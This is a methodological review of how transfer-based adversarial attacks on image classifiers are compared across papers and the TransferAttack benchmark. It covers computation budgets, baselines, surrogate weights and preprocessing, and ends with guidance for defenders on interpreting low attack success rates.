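Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose which older attacks to compare it with and how much computation each one gets. Since 2022, several groups have rerun these attacks under the same settings, and some rankings changed.

### One copy against twenty

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared five attacks that change the input: DI, the translation-invariant attack, dimmed copies, Admix, and variance tuning, which adds random noise. The tests were untargeted, with a budget of 16, on 5,000 images that all four networks classified correctly. Every attack used the same number of transformed copies per step. With five copies, DI, the oldest attack, did best in every case, and the translation-invariant attack often came second. Both also beat the other three with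 1 copy and with 20.

The later version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, shows how an unequal comparison reverses the result, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim.

| Attack | Copies per step | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.4 |
| Variance tuning | 20 | 68.6 |
| DI | 20 | 76.5 |

Variance tuning beats DI by 3 points when both attacks run at their usual settings, but it loses by 8 points when each uses 20 copies.

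*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* attributes DI's lead to greater diversity, measured by how much a transformation changes the surrogate's highest logit. The average change was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for shifting, 0.0004 for dimming, 0.0001 for noise and −0.035 for Admix. The paper treats Admix as the least diverse because its value is negative. But Admix's change is about twenty times that of shifting in absolute size, so the measure explains DI's first place better than Admix's last. The paper also ran each attack with only its core technique, so Admix probably lost its usual five brightness levels, which may partly explain its poor result.

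The finding that DI beats all its successors comes from a test that included only four of them, none newer than 2021. The test did not include spectrum simulation, SIA, BSR or L2T. DI also lost its lead on Google Cloud Vision, where Admix came first and all five attacks scored between 61% and 67%.

### Steps and running time

Researchers often try to compare attacks fairly by giving each the same number of steps. *SoK* argues that this favours slow attacks, because an attacker cares about the success they can get in the time available. It runs 11 attacks against DenseNet-201 with chosen target classes, first for 100 steps and then for 30 minutes per batch of images.

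With the same number of steps, momentum with DI looked slightly worse than momentum with dimmed copies. But it ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same running time. With enough steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it reached that level in less time than Admix took to run 40 steps.

More steps do not always help, however. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, untargeted attacks that relied on momentum alone converged within ten steps, and running them longer could reduce transfer. An untargeted attack in *SoK* also transferred best to an adversarially trained Inception v3 after about ten steps, although its loss on the surrogate kept rising throughout the run.

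The attacker can't easily tell when to stop. Success on the surrogate reaches 100% almost immediately, long before success on the victim levels off, and the surrogate's loss can keep improving after transfer has started to fall. Researchers can see the victim's output, so they can plot success on the victim against the number of steps. A comparison at one arbitrary step count may measure one attack before it converges and another after it has begun to overfit.

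### Gains that disappear on a better baseline

A new method can also look good because the attack it builds on is weak. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues tested more than 30 methods, most of them on ten surrogates, using 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8. They first searched for the best combination of momentum and input transformations, allowing one transformed copy per step. The best combination used DI, random shifts, uniform noise, random removal of patches of the perturbation, and a variant of momentum.

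They then added other methods to this combination and to plain I-FGSM. One was NAA, which attacks the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's prediction. The table shows their results converted to average untargeted success rates.

| Starting attack | Without NAA (%) | With NAA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 8.4 | 27.4 |
| Best combination | 57.6 | 57.4 |

NAA more than triples the success of I-FGSM but does not improve the stronger combined attack, so an attacker who can already use that combination has no reason to add NAA, at least on average over these surrogates.

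Li and colleagues also examined three methods, including variance tuning, that average gradients over random copies as part of a more elaborate formula. For each method, they built a simple baseline that used the same kind of random change and the same number of gradients, but not the formula. On average, each baseline did better than the method it was compared with. The benefit of these methods may therefore come mostly from the random copies and the averaging.

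Combining more transformations usually helped, but adding dimmed copies to the best combination lowered its success rate to 56.9%, and adding Admix lowered it to 55.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that the images had become too distorted. They kept each method's default strength, so milder versions might have helped.

Comparisons of attacks that query the victim have the same problem with baselines. *SoK* describes a paper whose new attack used four surrogates and needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for an older attack that used none. When the reviewers gave the older attack the same surrogates, by trying transferred examples first and querying only when those failed, it needed 117.

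Two careful evaluations can disagree when their settings differ. With a budget of 16 and a ResNet-50 surrogate, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* reports that GAPF, an attack that trains a generator, fooled a ViT on 72.5% of images, while DI fooled it on 36.9%. With a budget of 8 and a ResNet-152 surrogate, Li and colleagues measured 14.2% for GAPF and 50.5% for their combination. Halving the budget and using a better per-image attack were together enough to put GAPF far behind.

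### Weights, saved files and cropping

Two papers that name ResNet-50 as their surrogate may have used different models. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks, has updated its ResNets with weights trained on more heavily augmented images. The updated networks are more robust, and the researchers recommend them for future tests.

The choice of weights may explain a large discrepancy. In the 2020 paper that introduced the plain logit loss, 300 steps on ResNet-50 made VGG-16 predict the target class for 62.7% of images. In the new benchmark, the logit attack reached only 22.8% with the same budget and number of steps. Zhang and colleagues found that blending photographs during training, a common form of augmentation, makes a surrogate much worse for transfer. The two tests may also differ in other details, so testing this explanation would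 require rerunning the attack on both sets of weights.

Some papers test examples that nobody could send to a real service, because their pixel values include fractions such as 104.8 and an image file normally stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues therefore advise saving each example as a PNG or JPG file before testing it. Rounding changes a value by at most 0.5, which should matter little with a budget of 16. JPG compression can change the pixels much more and may remove part of the perturbation.

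The victim model may then resize and crop the file. For a ResNet-50 victim, Li and colleagues followed the model's standard set-up, resizing each example to 256 pixels a side and keeping the central 224 by 224 pixels. Including each victim's usual processing lowered the average success rate of I-FGSM from 13.8% to 12.2%. Many earlier papers had skipped this processing.

### The TransferAttack benchmark

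TransferAttack, the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, compares attacks within each category, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The test models are the same ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The defences are an adversarially trained network, a denoising network, a classifier that adds random noise, and two methods that clean the image first (NRP and DiffPure).

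The table shows untargeted results for attacks that transform the input. The benchmark's published average covers all 13 models, including the surrogate. The last two columns are calculated from the benchmark's figures for each model and exclude the surrogate. The gradient counts assume ten steps and the number of copies given in each attack's paper.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Published average (%) | Seven ordinary victims (%) | Five defences (%) |
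|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (no transformation) | 10 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| DI | 10 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Dimmed copies | 50 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| Admix | 150 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.7 |
| DEM | Several per step | 68.1 | 76.4 | 50.2 |
| Spectrum simulation | 200 | 68.7 | 75.6 | 53.1 |
| SIA | 200 | 71.1 | 81.0 | 51.7 |
| BSR | 200 | 74.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| L2T | 100, plus 100 loss evaluations | 76.4 | 85.5 | 59.2 |
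| OPS | Depends on its settings | 91.2 | 96.5 | 82.0 |

Progress since 2020 has been uneven. DEM, a 2020 attack that resizes the image at several scales per step, scores above seven of the 15 later attacks in the full table and ties with one. Three of the 15 score below even DI.

The translation-invariant attack averages only 38.8%, although it often came second in the 2022 evaluation. The two evaluations probably used different versions of the attack. Wang and colleagues describe the fast version, which blurs one gradient. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of copies, so they must have shifted the image itself. Li and colleagues found that shifting works better than blurring, which fits the earlier doubt about whether the blur imitates an average over shifts.

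### Why DI ranks first in one test and low in another

DI led the 2022 evaluation, but Admix beats it by 7 points in TransferAttack. Both results can be right because the two attacks computed the same number of gradients per image only in the 2022 evaluation. In TransferAttack, Admix computes 150 gradients per image, if it keeps its usual settings, and DI computes 10.

Going from 1 copy to 20 raised DI's success by 11 points in the test on Inception v3 and ResNet-50. As a rough estimate, the same gain would lift its TransferAttack average to about 61%, above Admix but still well below BSR and L2T. DEM is more direct evidence because it is close to DI with several gradients per step. It does about as well as spectrum simulation, but not as well as SIA or BSR.

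The best recent attacks therefore probably have an advantage beyond using more computation. L2T also scores higher than BSR while using half as many gradients, although it needs extra evaluations of the loss. The evidence is firmer for targeted attacks. When Peng and colleagues allowed one transformed image per step, BSR beat DI by a wide margin, and later retuning of DI closed less than half of the gap.

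OPS is harder to judge. With ten operators and ten perturbations for each, it would compute 1,000 gradients in ten steps, five times as many as BSR. But in the SIA and BSR papers, extra copies stopped helping at around 20, so computation alone is unlikely to explain its 17-point lead over BSR. Running DI, BSR and OPS with 1,000 gradients each would show how much of the lead remains.

### Where the text and the targeted table disagree

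The targeted part of the benchmark includes attacks designed for chosen labels and some designed for untargeted use. The gradient counts below assume 300 steps and, as before, the number of copies given in each attack's paper.

| Attack | Designed for | Gradients per image | Published average (%) | Seven ordinary victims (%) | Five defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-universality | Targeted | 600 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
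| Object-based input (ODI) | Targeted | 300 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 6.4 |
| BSR | Untargeted | 6,000 | 23.6 | 27.0 | 3.6 |
| OPS | Untargeted | Depends on its settings | 37.7 | 23.7 | 47.9 |
| Everywhere | Targeted | 3,000 | 41.3 | 54.0 | 11.8 |
| L2T | Untargeted | 3,000, plus 3,000 loss evaluations | 56.6 | 77.6 | 18.5 |

Including the surrogate in the average matters much more here than in the untargeted table. Self-universality always succeeds on the surrogate, which contributes 7.7 points to its average of 10.8%. Its average over the 12 victims is 3.4%.

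L2T does better than Everywhere on ten of the 12 victim models and equally well on the other two, although Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the state of the art on nearly all of them. They may have meant only among attacks designed for targeted use, which their table lists separately. The four targeted designs in the full table average 20.7%, compared with 31.9% for the five untargeted ones. Of the four, only Everywhere clearly supports the paper's claim that targeted designs generally outperform untargeted ones.

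L2T and Everywhere compute the same number of gradients by this count, so L2T's lead doesn't come from extra gradients. BSR computes twice as many and does much worse than either. L2T may benefit from the 300 steps, which give it far longer to adjust its choice of operations than the ten steps of an untargeted run.

Every attack except OPS is weak against the adversarially trained network and the random-noise classifier, but the denoising network predicts the target class for 86.8% of L2T's examples and 56.3% of Everywhere's. The researchers also conclude that all the attacks are weak against defences, which overstates these results.

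The OPS results contradict the conclusion on all five defences, with success rates from 36.3% to 70.0%. These figures are surprising because OPS does only half as well on ordinary victims, which are normally much easier to attack. On the adversarially trained network, OPS reaches 45.2%, while no other attack in the table exceeds 0.2%.

One possible explanation is that the scoring mistakenly counted any wrong label on the defences as a success. The figures look very much like untargeted results when compared with DEM's untargeted scores.

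| Defence | OPS, reported as targeted (%) | DEM, untargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Denoising network | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| Random-noise classifier | 36.3 | 36.0 |
| NRP | 48.8 | 59.3 |
| DiffPure | 39.1 | 35.6 |

The resemblance does not prove an error. OPS is also unusually strong against defences in the untargeted test, so its perturbations may survive them. But anyone planning to rely on OPS as a targeted attack on defended models should check the predicted labels first.

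### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair comparison needs the same images, target labels, perturbation budget, surrogate weights and victim processing for every attack. It also needs several surrogates. Li and colleagues found that, with plain I-FGSM as the starting point, the feature attack FIA beat NAA on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 but lost to it on the other eight surrogates. Testing on ResNet-50 alone would have made FIA look like the better attack.

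Each attack should get the same total number of gradients, but not necessarily the same number of steps. An attack with 200 gradients can take ten steps with 20 copies at each step or 200 steps with one copy at each, and the better choice differs between attacks. Researchers could let each attack use its best split between steps and copies, and plot success against the total number of gradients.

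Counting gradients leaves out the time spent transforming the input. In Peng and colleagues' test, ODI and DI computed the same number of gradients, but ODI took fourteen times as long because it renders a 3D scene. Running time includes the transformation, but it also depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Reporting both would let readers see whether an attack performs better because it uses each gradient more effectively or only because it computes more of them.

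The methods also have to be tuned equally. A new attack is usually tuned carefully while older ones keep their default settings, and DI's gain of 14 points from retuning shows how much this can matter. Li and colleagues tuned the methods they compared on 500 separate images, then tested them on 15 additional victims not used in the tuning. Testing on these victims is closest to a real transfer attack, where the attacker can't adjust anything to the victim.

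### How a defender should read a low success rate

A low success rate means that this attack usually failed with this surrogate and these settings. If an attack fails on all 1,000 test images, its true success rate on similar images is probably below 0.3%, but a different attack could succeed more often.

Results from *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* show that relying on one attack can be misleading. The table gives the percentage of images that each model misclassified. The attack in the last column uses an adversarially trained surrogate, and the other two use an ordinary ResNet-50.

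| Victim | Before any attack | Plain iterative attack | DI | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (no defence) | 0 | 79.6 | 99.0 | 77.7 |
| DiffPure | 8.3 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 69.4 |
| Adversarially trained network | 22.2 | 22.1 | 22.9 | 62.0 |

Switching to the robust surrogate raises DiffPure's error rate from 16.1% to 69.4%. A defender who tested DiffPure only with DI would wrongly conclude that it stops most transfer attacks. A defender who picked the attack that works best on ordinary models would also miss this weakness, because the robust surrogate is the least effective choice against the undefended network.

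DI scored 22.9% against the adversarially trained network, but the network already misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered images, so DI added almost no errors. Errors on unaltered images probably also explain why even plain I-FGSM scores 39.7% against the adversarially trained network in TransferAttack. Defenders should measure the error rate on unaltered images first and report the increase.

They should also check that the attack works by running it on the surrogate and on an undefended model. If it fails there, the test gives little evidence about the defence. If it works, they should then try other attacks, including ones from robust surrogates and ones with more steps.

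Defenders can see their own model's output, so they can also count the images on which at least one attack succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on 20% of images and never on the same ones, 40% of the images have a working adversarial example. For an attacker with a single attempt, 20% is the better estimate of the success rate, and for one who can submit both examples, 40% is better.
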